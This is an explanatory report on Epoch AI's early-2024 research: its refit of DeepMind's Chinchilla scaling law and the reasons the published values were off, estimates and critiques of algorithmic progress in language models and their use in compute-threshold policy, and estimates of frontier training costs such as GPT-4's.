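# Epoch AI in early 2024: algorithmic progress, the Chinchilla replication, training costs and the supply of text

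## Epoch AI and its check of the Chinchilla scaling law

Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI systems and uses it to forecast how the technology will develop. It began in April 2022, funded early on mostly by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and became known for a database of notable machine-learning models that records each model's size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Between January and June 2024, Epoch published four studies of what drives AI progress. They estimate how fast training algorithms improve and how much it costs to train the largest models, recheck a widely used formula called the Chinchilla scaling law, and forecast when developers will run out of public human text. Epoch was also turning its database into a public data service. The Chinchilla law matters beyond the recheck because Epoch uses formulas of this kind to measure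 algorithmic progress and project demand for text.

A language model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets by having the model predict text one token at a time. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. Training compute C is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

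A developer with a fixed compute budget C can train a big model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. With a good scaling law, the developer can find the compute-optimal split before paying for the training run.

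### The formula and the three methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied how the best split between parameters and training data changes with compute. For their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. OpenAI researchers had concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data. Developers had followed that advice, and models had reached 530 billion parameters while their training sets stayed near 300 billion tokens.

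Hoffmann and colleagues came at the question in three ways. The training-curve method takes the loss curves of all the runs and picks out, for each amount of compute, the model with the lowest loss. The fixed-budget method sets nine compute budgets, trains models of many sizes at each, and draws a parabola through the losses to find the bottom of the valley. The parametric fit (the paper's "Approach 3") fits one formula to all the final losses at once:

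L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

In all three methods, the best parameter count N grows as a power of compute, C^a. The training-curve method gave a = 0.50, the fixed-budget method 0.49 and the parametric fit 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at roughly equal rates. Small differences in the exponent add up over many orders of magnitude of compute. At the compute DeepMind had used to train its earlier model Gopher, the three methods gave optimal sizes of 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to a slight bend in the data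 combined with the greater weight that the parametric fit gives to large runs.

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb. But under the Chinchilla scaling formula, the best model for that budget would have been much smaller.

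People used the formula anyway, because it covers cases that the other two methods don't. A company that serves a model to many users often prefers to overtrain a smaller model, using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model costs less to run. Only the parametric fit predicts the loss of such a model. In their summary on Epoch's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list work that used DeepMind's fitted values to study inference costs, carbon footprints and the risk of running out of data. The list includes several of Epoch's own studies.

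### Reading the data off a figure

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they refitted the formula using a scatter plot from the DeepMind paper. The plot is stored as vector graphics and shows each training run as a colored circle. A circle's horizontal position gives the training compute, its vertical position gives the model size, and its color gives the loss. The number of tokens follows from C = 6ND. The color scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of the loss to about 0.01.

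This gave 245 points. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, and fitted the remaining 240 using DeepMind's method. This method starts from a grid of initial values and minimizes a Huber function of the differences between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, which limits the influence of outliers. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 240 points at random with replacement, refitted, and repeated this 4,000 times. The spread of the resulting estimates gave the standard error.

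| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | The same fit, less rounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.4 (1293.2) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |

The important differences are in E and β. Epoch's fit has a higher E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and a higher β, which makes the data term fall faster as tokens are added. B also changes fivefold, but it is so poorly determined that the change is within the noise.

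### Why the published values were off

In the first version of its paper, in April 2024, Epoch showed that DeepMind's published formula was off by 0.05 on average when compared with the reconstructed data, but could not explain why. Epoch did not rule out that DeepMind had plotted its data wrongly, and asked for clarification. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied publicly, and the second version of Epoch's paper, in May, gives two explanations for the mismatch.

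One cause is rounding. The source file of DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.2849, which the printed page rounds to 0.28. Because β is an exponent, the two versions of D^β differ at 10^11 tokens by a factor of 10^(11 × 0.0049), or 1.13, so the printed formula makes the data term about 13% too large. In units of loss, the term is 0.34 instead of 0.30, and this error alone accounts for most of the average miss.

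The other is an optimizer that stopped early. An optimizer of the type DeepMind used improves its answer step by step and halts when the improvement falls below a fixed threshold. DeepMind's code averaged the error over the training runs when it should have summed it. With about 400 runs, averaging made every improvement about 400 times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. Epoch's researchers repeated the mistake on their reconstructed points and got DeepMind's published values, which is strong confirmation of both the diagnosis and the reconstruction.

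Besiroglu and colleagues separate the effect of rounding from that of the early stop using log-likelihoods, which measure how probable a set of parameter values makes the observed data. The printed values have a log-likelihood of 562, the less rounded ones 838, and Epoch's best fit 880. Rounding therefore accounts for 276 of the total gap of 318, or 87%, and the early stop accounts for the other 42. Even a gap of 42 would arise by chance only about once in 10^16 tries.

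The early stop also explains an implausibly narrow confidence interval in the DeepMind paper. For the parametric fit, Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% confidence interval for a (the range of values that the data leave plausible) of 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes their own estimate of 0.46. Epoch's standard error implies an interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many. Epoch had 240, so DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs (nearer 500,000 with less rounding). It had a little over 400. Besiroglu and colleagues considered whether DeepMind had also fed in losses from partway through each run, but thought this unlikely because the paper describes using only final losses. An optimizer that stops early is a simpler explanation, because each bootstrap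 refit halts before the resampled data have moved it very far, so the refits barely differ.

DeepMind doesn't appear to have released the underlying losses since. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, October 2026), which has an author at Google DeepMind, still uses the points that Epoch read off the figure.

The accuracy of the reading therefore matters, and Derek Jones (2024) checked it in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* by extracting the same circles directly from the PDF. His compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10%, which he attributed to how Epoch had estimated the position of the axis labels. Refitting with his sizes changed E from 1.82 to 1.80 and α from 0.35 to 0.33 and left β unchanged, all within the standard errors. Even that small correction is probably unnecessary, because Jones had calibrated the axis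 on a dashed line that is labeled 40 billion parameters but is actually at 39.554 billion. He found this by checking the neighboring plot after an exchange with Besiroglu, and he also found that on a logarithmic axis this 1% error is enough to cause the 10% difference. Epoch's axis coordinates, which he quotes, put the line at 39.55 billion.

### The best split at Chinchilla's own compute

What did the error do to the advice? Put D = C/(6N) into the formula, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. The condition for the lowest loss is

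αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so at the optimum the two shortfalls, each multiplied by its exponent, are equal. Solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

Chinchilla's compute was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, so C/6 is 9.8 × 10^22. With Epoch's values, the first factor is 0.12 and the second is 6.1 × 10^11. The best model then has 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is almost exactly the model DeepMind built. With DeepMind's less rounded values, the factors are 1.30 and 3.1 × 10^10, which gives 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens and a ratio of 59. Besiroglu and colleagues put that ratio at about 70. DeepMind's values as printed give 32 billion parameters and a ratio of 93.

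Rounding causes most of the poor fit but less than half of the error in the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. Restoring the digits lowers the ratio from 93 to 59, and running the optimizer to the end lowers it further to 18.

Following the bad advice does less harm than these ratios suggest, because loss changes little near the best split between model size and training data. If Epoch's fit is right, a developer who chose the 41-billion-parameter model would get a loss about 0.003 higher than the best possible. A developer with the right split could reach that same loss with 11% less compute, which would save a significant amount of money on a large run.

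### Later tests of the law

Epoch's refit brought the parametric fit into agreement with the other two methods, which made the 20-to-1 rule look stronger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts DeepMind lists for its models differ from those calculated from the listed architectures, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They reran Epoch's fitting code with three interpretations of the model sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

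Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the model sizes on purpose. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters but leaves it constant as compute grows. Adding a fixed number to every size had a more harmful effect, pushing α anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48 and making the best ratio rise or fall with compute. This is a realistic mistake, since researchers differ on whether to count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla, which seems right for errors in the model sizes.

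The five runs that Epoch dropped are a bigger worry. In an appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues repeat the fit with them included, and β rises from 0.37 to 0.45. They report an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter and treat this as support for the rule. But putting the parameter values from their table into the equation above, at Chinchilla's compute, gives about 6. There are decent reasons to leave these runs out, since nobody would choose 0.4 tokens per parameter and the formula fits them badly. Still, it's uncomfortable that five of 245 points can change the answer by a factor of three.

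A second group, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), reached the same result in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. To check their software, they fitted the 217 of Epoch's points that were below 10^21 FLOP. They got a β between 0.41 and 0.46, depending on how they measured error, and these fits imply 6 to 8 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute. Chinchilla's better performance than Gopher doesn't establish the best ratio either, because Gopher had about 1 token per parameter. Epoch says its own fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, a range that covers most of these estimates.

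Czech and colleagues mainly study the fixed-budget method, which most people had considered the safe one. Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used it. The method fits a parabola to the losses at a fixed budget, but the true loss curve is steeper on one side than the other whenever α and β differ, so the parabola's lowest point misses the true minimum. On noise-free data generated from DeepMind's published formula, the error is tolerable. The method underestimates the best number of tokens by 0.3% if the model sizes stay close to the optimum and by 5.1% if they range widely around it.

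The errors are larger in real experiments, mainly because researchers have to guess the optimum in advance and often place their runs to one side of it. For Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Czech and colleagues estimate that the fixed-budget method recommends about 60% too many tokens, which wastes 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million. On Epoch's Chinchilla points, the same comparison gives a waste of 37.9%, which drops to 12.5% once they remove off-center runs and budgets where the curve is too flat to have a clear minimum. In both cases they measure waste against a parametric fit to the same data, which has the fragility just described, so the 37.9% partly reflects the remaining disagreement between the two methods.

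Mlodozeniec and Frei looked at the loss instead of the split. They ran the standard parametric fit on four sets of training runs, including Epoch's Chinchilla points, then searched for other parameter values that matched the same data at least as well. They extrapolated all of these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, at 20 tokens per parameter. Within each set of runs, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of at least 14, and by a factor of 146 in the worst case.

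Part of that spread arose because the standard search had missed the best available fit by between 2% and 180%. Better optimization would narrow the spread but might not remove it. In a simulated example with a simpler three-parameter formula, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two fits were both within 1% of the best possible, yet the two disagreed by a factor of 75.

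## How fast training algorithms improved

The Chinchilla formula describes how much a model gains from more parameters and more text when training methods stay the same. But methods improved, so a developer in 2023 could get more out of a given amount of compute than one in 2014. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured this improvement in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by adding the calendar year to the formula.

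The researchers define algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 2 × 10^24, so its effective compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

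### Adding time to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the tests themselves. Each model had a perplexity score, the exponential of its loss, on WikiText (Wikipedia text) or Penn Treebank (newspaper text), both long-used tests. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they also knew the publication date, the number of parameters and the size of the training set. The main fit uses at most three models per paper, which removes about 50 of these.

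They then multiplied parameters and data by efficiency factors that grow exponentially with time:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication year and Y₀ a reference year. Putting these into the Chinchilla formula gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α′ = α_year/α and β′ = β_year/β. The rate of progress in using data is therefore a ratio. Its numerator is how fast the data term shrinks with each passing year, and its denominator is how fast the term shrinks as the training set grows. An error in either one goes straight into the answer.

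Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of this formula, including some with separate exponents for each test and some with exponents that change over time. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each variant to all the language models but one, predicting the result for the one left out, and repeating this for every language model. The variant they chose has separate values of A and B for each test but the same exponents and rates of progress for all tests, and it drops E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data. It explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

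Effective data doubles when exp(β′T) = 2, which gives a doubling time of T_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2. The doubling time for effective parameters is T_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

With the paper's point estimates (α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040, β_year = 0.036), effective parameters double in almost 12 years and effective data in about 9 months. Effective compute, which combines the two, doubles every 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4 months.

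Only the total rate of progress is reasonably well determined. Neither of the two rates that make it up is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, and when Ho and colleagues resampled the data, one went up as the other went down. If the point estimates are right, nearly all of the progress came from getting more out of each token, which would also be a way around a shortage of text.

### The results and the 22,000-fold headline

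The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Pooling the ten best variants gives a halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Ho and colleagues also used a cruder method, taking an older model and looking for later ones that matched it with less compute. This gave halving times of about 15 months for Megatron-LM, 6 for GPT-2 and 7 for Gopher.

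"Algorithmic progress in language models" uses Shapley values to divide the credit for improvement between algorithms and scale. These values average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Scaling up parameters and data accounts for 60–95% of the improvement between pairs of well-known models, and algorithms account for 5–40%. The algorithmic share is largest in the early years and smallest after 2018, when developers' spending on compute began to grow much faster.

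The transformer stands out among the algorithmic changes. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. It cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to about two years of progress at the average rate.

The most quoted figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who write that between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This doesn't quite follow from their halving time of 8.4 months, which compounds to a factor of about 7,400 over nine years. Over ten years it compounds to about 20,000, so the figure holds only if 2014 and 2023 both count in full. The confidence interval for the halving time matters far more than the extra year, however. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months compounds to about 190,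 and one of 4.5 months to 17 million.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000× figure a naive extrapolation. Their data show no gain that large, or even one of 10,000×. They would not expect to see one, since hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to compare. They also warn that some methods help only at certain scales, and that their results are not compelling evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a huge one.

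### Labs choose their own compute

The formula treats all labs in a given year as having equally good algorithms. They don't, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the differences need not cancel out. A lab tries its methods in small experiments before deciding how big a training run to pay for. The size of the run therefore depends on how good the lab's algorithms are, which the regression doesn't include.

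If the labs with the best algorithms also train on the most data, perhaps because both come from strong engineering, the fit attributes gains from algorithms to data. The exponent β is then too high, and because β is the denominator, the estimate of progress is too low. The bias reverses if labs with better algorithms use modest training sets because they can lead the market without paying for larger ones. The fit then underestimates how useful data is, so β is too low and the estimate of progress is too high.

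Whitfill thinks the second case may be the real one, because Ho and colleagues' β is suspiciously small. They estimated it at 0.04, while experiments that hold algorithms fixed, including Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla data, give about 0.37. Using the larger value would divide the rate of progress by nine and lengthen the halving time from eight months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate.

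Whitfill also ran a simulation with Ho and colleagues' dataset sizes and dates but made-up losses, setting true progress at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when hidden algorithm quality had a correlation of +0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The higher figure is roughly the rate that Ho and colleagues found for data. The exact numbers depend on how much labs differ, which he had to assume.

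Ho and colleagues had noticed the small exponent and offered a different explanation in an appendix. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In much of that range, formulas with large and small exponents give curves with similar slopes, so it is hard to tell from the data which exponent is right. Ho and colleagues also considered whether dropping E had caused the small exponent, but they gave this little weight because variants with E produced similar exponents.

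The ninefold correction is probably too large, because it changes β but not β_year, and some errors would shrink both. For example, a formula without E treats the whole loss as if it could fall to zero, which lowers the apparent effects of data and time together and leaves their ratio about right. Ho and colleagues' check is only weak evidence against this explanation, because they could barely estimate E. Whitfill's general point holds either way. Nobody knows the correlation between a lab's algorithms and the size of its runs, and it can't be estimated by collecting more data of the same kind.

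### Gains that appear only at scale

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models and measured how much compute each of the main innovations saved. Newer activation functions, position encodings, normalization methods, learning-rate schedules and optimizers mostly saved less than a factor of two each. The full set, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to the transformer, saved 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap.

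Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested. These were 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is 76×, about 1/290 of 22,000×.

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. In their runs it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and broke down the total gain since 2012 as follows:

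| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| OpenAI's 2020 scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from one invention that helped more as budgets grew, rather than from a stream of new ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, illustrates this with a world in which everyone adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. In that world, Epoch's method would still record algorithmic progress every year.

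The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress measured against transformers is zero.

The evidence for the 352× is thin. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the comparison with 2023 models rests on an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs have had much less tuning than transformers and that better settings could narrow the gap. They also lowered their total from 6,930× in the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference to 3,360× in the latest version. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent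 Algorithms* points to an underestimate, citing two papers in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts also grows with compute and reaches 7× or 20×, compared with the 2× that Gundlach and colleagues used.

The two estimates also cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total for 2012–2023 with Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, which starts in 2014. That comparison leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Over the full eleven years, Ho and colleagues' halving time would give about 54,000×, and the unexplained factor would be 16.

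### Ho's reassessment and the role of data

Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, discussed both objections in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreed that a few scale-dependent changes could explain much of the measured gains, though he was wary of the long extrapolation.

He also thinks the term "algorithmic progress" is somewhat misleading, because most of the improvement may come from better data. The 2024 study could not separate better data from better algorithms. Ho cites Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and developers' move from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text. One powerful technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with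 3% of the training compute. Part of that saving comes from how analysts count compute, since they normally leave out what went into the larger model.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data was worth 12.0× in compute and the newest recipe 3.7×. Both together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, much less than the 44× from multiplying the separate gains. This supports Ho on data, at least for small models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. They also note that many recipe changes are meant to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that can't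 be measured in small runs.

Ho accepted much of the criticism and raised his best guess to 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The new estimate covers all training, including the post-training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model, and draws on several newer studies with higher numbers. He admits that such a high rate is hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs, yet 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient.

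### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of the newer studies estimate how quickly the compute needed to match an old model falls, and others estimate how much algorithms contribute to the best new models. The first rate tends to be much higher because developers who are catching up can distill from an existing better model, which developers at the frontier don't have.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures only catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability level. For each level, it tracks the model that got there with the least compute, using releases from 2023 to 2025. The median trend is 16× a year and a weighted average is 60×, but the trends are based on few models. The post's overall forecast for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

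Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold with small ones included. At the frontier, though, more compute explained 80–90% of performance. Improvements shared across the field were equivalent to 7.5 times the compute over the period, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

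Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, with a shared training recipe within each family, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms and data. Their central estimate is 6× a year, but estimates from the three families range from 1× to 50×. The method assumes that gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

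| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
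| Ho's 2026 guess | All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

A rate of 2–3× a year describes pre-training progress up to 2023 reasonably well, if it includes gains from better data and growing budgets. The case for 10× a year depends on post-training, and there is little public data on post-training compute.

### Compute thresholds and automated research

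Forecasters often multiply algorithmic progress by the growth in physical compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines hardware that improves by 1.5× a year, investment that grows by 2.5× a year, and better algorithms to estimate about 10× more effective compute each year. This method is fine for describing the past. But if algorithmic gains depend on scale, a slowdown in physical compute would reduce them too, and growth in effective compute would slow for both reasons.

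Algorithmic progress matters to lawmakers because most AI-specific thresholds are based on training compute, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, used 10^26. As training gets more efficient, equally capable models fall below a fixed threshold. If efficiency improves 2.7× a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 after 28 months. That drop would take a year at Ho's 10× and about five years at Patel and Han's 1.57×. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Ho and colleagues on this problem and recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

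The same problem affects proposals to limit AI development by international agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the rate of 3× a year to estimate that a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year and concludes that compute limits would eventually become unworkable unless governments also restricted research.

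Forethought draws a more hopeful conclusion about such limits in its notes. If most gains appear only at large scale, a cap on the size of training runs also holds back algorithmic progress, so there is less need to restrict research. Forethought adds that a government that let compute grow would, conversely, find it hard to keep better algorithms from being discovered. The fast catch-up rates count against the hopeful conclusion, since small models have improved enormously. But some of that improvement came from distilling larger models, and a cap would limit how good those could get.

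The other main use is in forecasting what happens when AI does AI research. If better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they then improve the software, progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. In Tadepalli's model (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026), this requires efficiency to double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Drawing on Ho and colleagues among others, he estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms (about 2.5×) and research effort by 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of one, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

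AI must also become able to do new kinds of research task fast enough, and both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. No other input affected the share nearly as much. Using Ho's figure of 10× a year would raise the ratio to 2.7, while using Patel and Han's 1.57× would lower it to 0.5. Neither figure is a proper substitute for the model's input, which is the efficiency of running AI systems, because both describe training.

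Ho also objects that these forecasts attribute all past efficiency gains to researchers, including gains that came from scaling up training compute. With compute held fixed, the same research effort would produce less. He still thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is possible, but less likely than he previously thought.

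## What frontier models cost to train, and how Epoch published its data

Better algorithms make it cheaper to match an older model, but the newest models keep getting more expensive because developers train them with far more compute. Developers rarely publish these costs, so *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated them from public information about chips, training times and hardware prices. The team came from Epoch and Stanford University, and the work was funded by Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on AI.

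They started with the 276 models in Epoch's database that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and December 2023. From these they kept the 41 frontier models, meaning those among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for cloud rental.

### Three ways to count

The cost of a training run can be calculated in more than one way because the chips remain usable afterward. Cottier and colleagues prefer to count the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus the cost of electricity. The hardware includes the AI chips, the other server components and the network that connects the servers.

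The second method uses rental prices instead of purchase prices, multiplying the hours of chip time by what a cloud company would charge to rent out the same chip. Cottier and colleagues used the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from cloud companies were often well below the public rates.

Both methods cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. The third covers the model's whole development by adding the compute for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, and the pay of researchers, engineers and managers. This takes much more work and requires a list of the people involved, so Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

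### GPT-4's $800 million cluster and $40 million run

The first method depends on how fast hardware loses value. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses value as newer chips offer more performance per dollar, at a rate r of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year. After one year, a chip keeps 10^(−0.14), or 72%, of its value. The cost of a run then takes two steps:

Start value = purchase price × 10^(−r × age in years)

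Amortized cost ≈ start value × length of run in years × r ln 10

The factor r ln 10 is 0.32, the fraction of the hardware's value lost per year at the start of the run. The second formula treats the decline as a straight line, which is accurate enough for short runs. For a full-year run, it gives a loss of 32%, while the exact figure is 28%.

GPT-4 trained on A100 chips, which Nvidia released in May 2020. Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery, so they count depreciation from August 2020. Training finished in August 2022. The paper's text doesn't give the length of the run, but three months fits its other numbers. The chips would then have been 1.75 years old when training started. At that age they keep 57% of their value, so hardware that cost $800 million was worth about $455 million. Over three months it lost 8% of that (0.25 × 0.32), or $37 million. Electricity makes up 9%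 of the total cost of an average run, and adding it brings the total to $40 million.

Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone had to put up $800 million before training could start, so that figure matters to a company deciding whether it can afford to compete. The run itself used up $40 million, and that is the figure to compare with GPT-4's revenue, because the cluster was still worth over $400 million when the run ended and could train other models or serve users.

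The method doesn't charge GPT-4 for the $345 million in value that the chips lost before the run began. This is reasonable if the chips were used for other work during those 21 months. But Cottier and colleagues assumed the purchase date based on the chip's release. If the cluster was new when training started, and cost the same, the run used up $64 million of hardware instead of $37 million.

The chips may also have held their value better than the formula implies. Cottier and colleagues list the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17%, whereas r = 0.14 implies a fall of 48% over two years. The choice of r has a fairly small effect on the estimated costs, because a faster decline leaves the chips worth less at the start of the run but takes a larger share of that value during it. Raising r to 0.18 increased the estimates by 10% on average, and lowering it to 0.10 reduced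 them by 15%.

### Growth rates agree, but cost levels don't

The amortized cost of frontier training runs grew by 2.4× a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Using cloud prices instead gives 2.5× (2.1× to 3.1×). Both methods use the same estimates of chip-hours and differ mainly in the price per hour, so some agreement is to be expected, but it does mean that the trend doesn't depend on how one prices the hardware.

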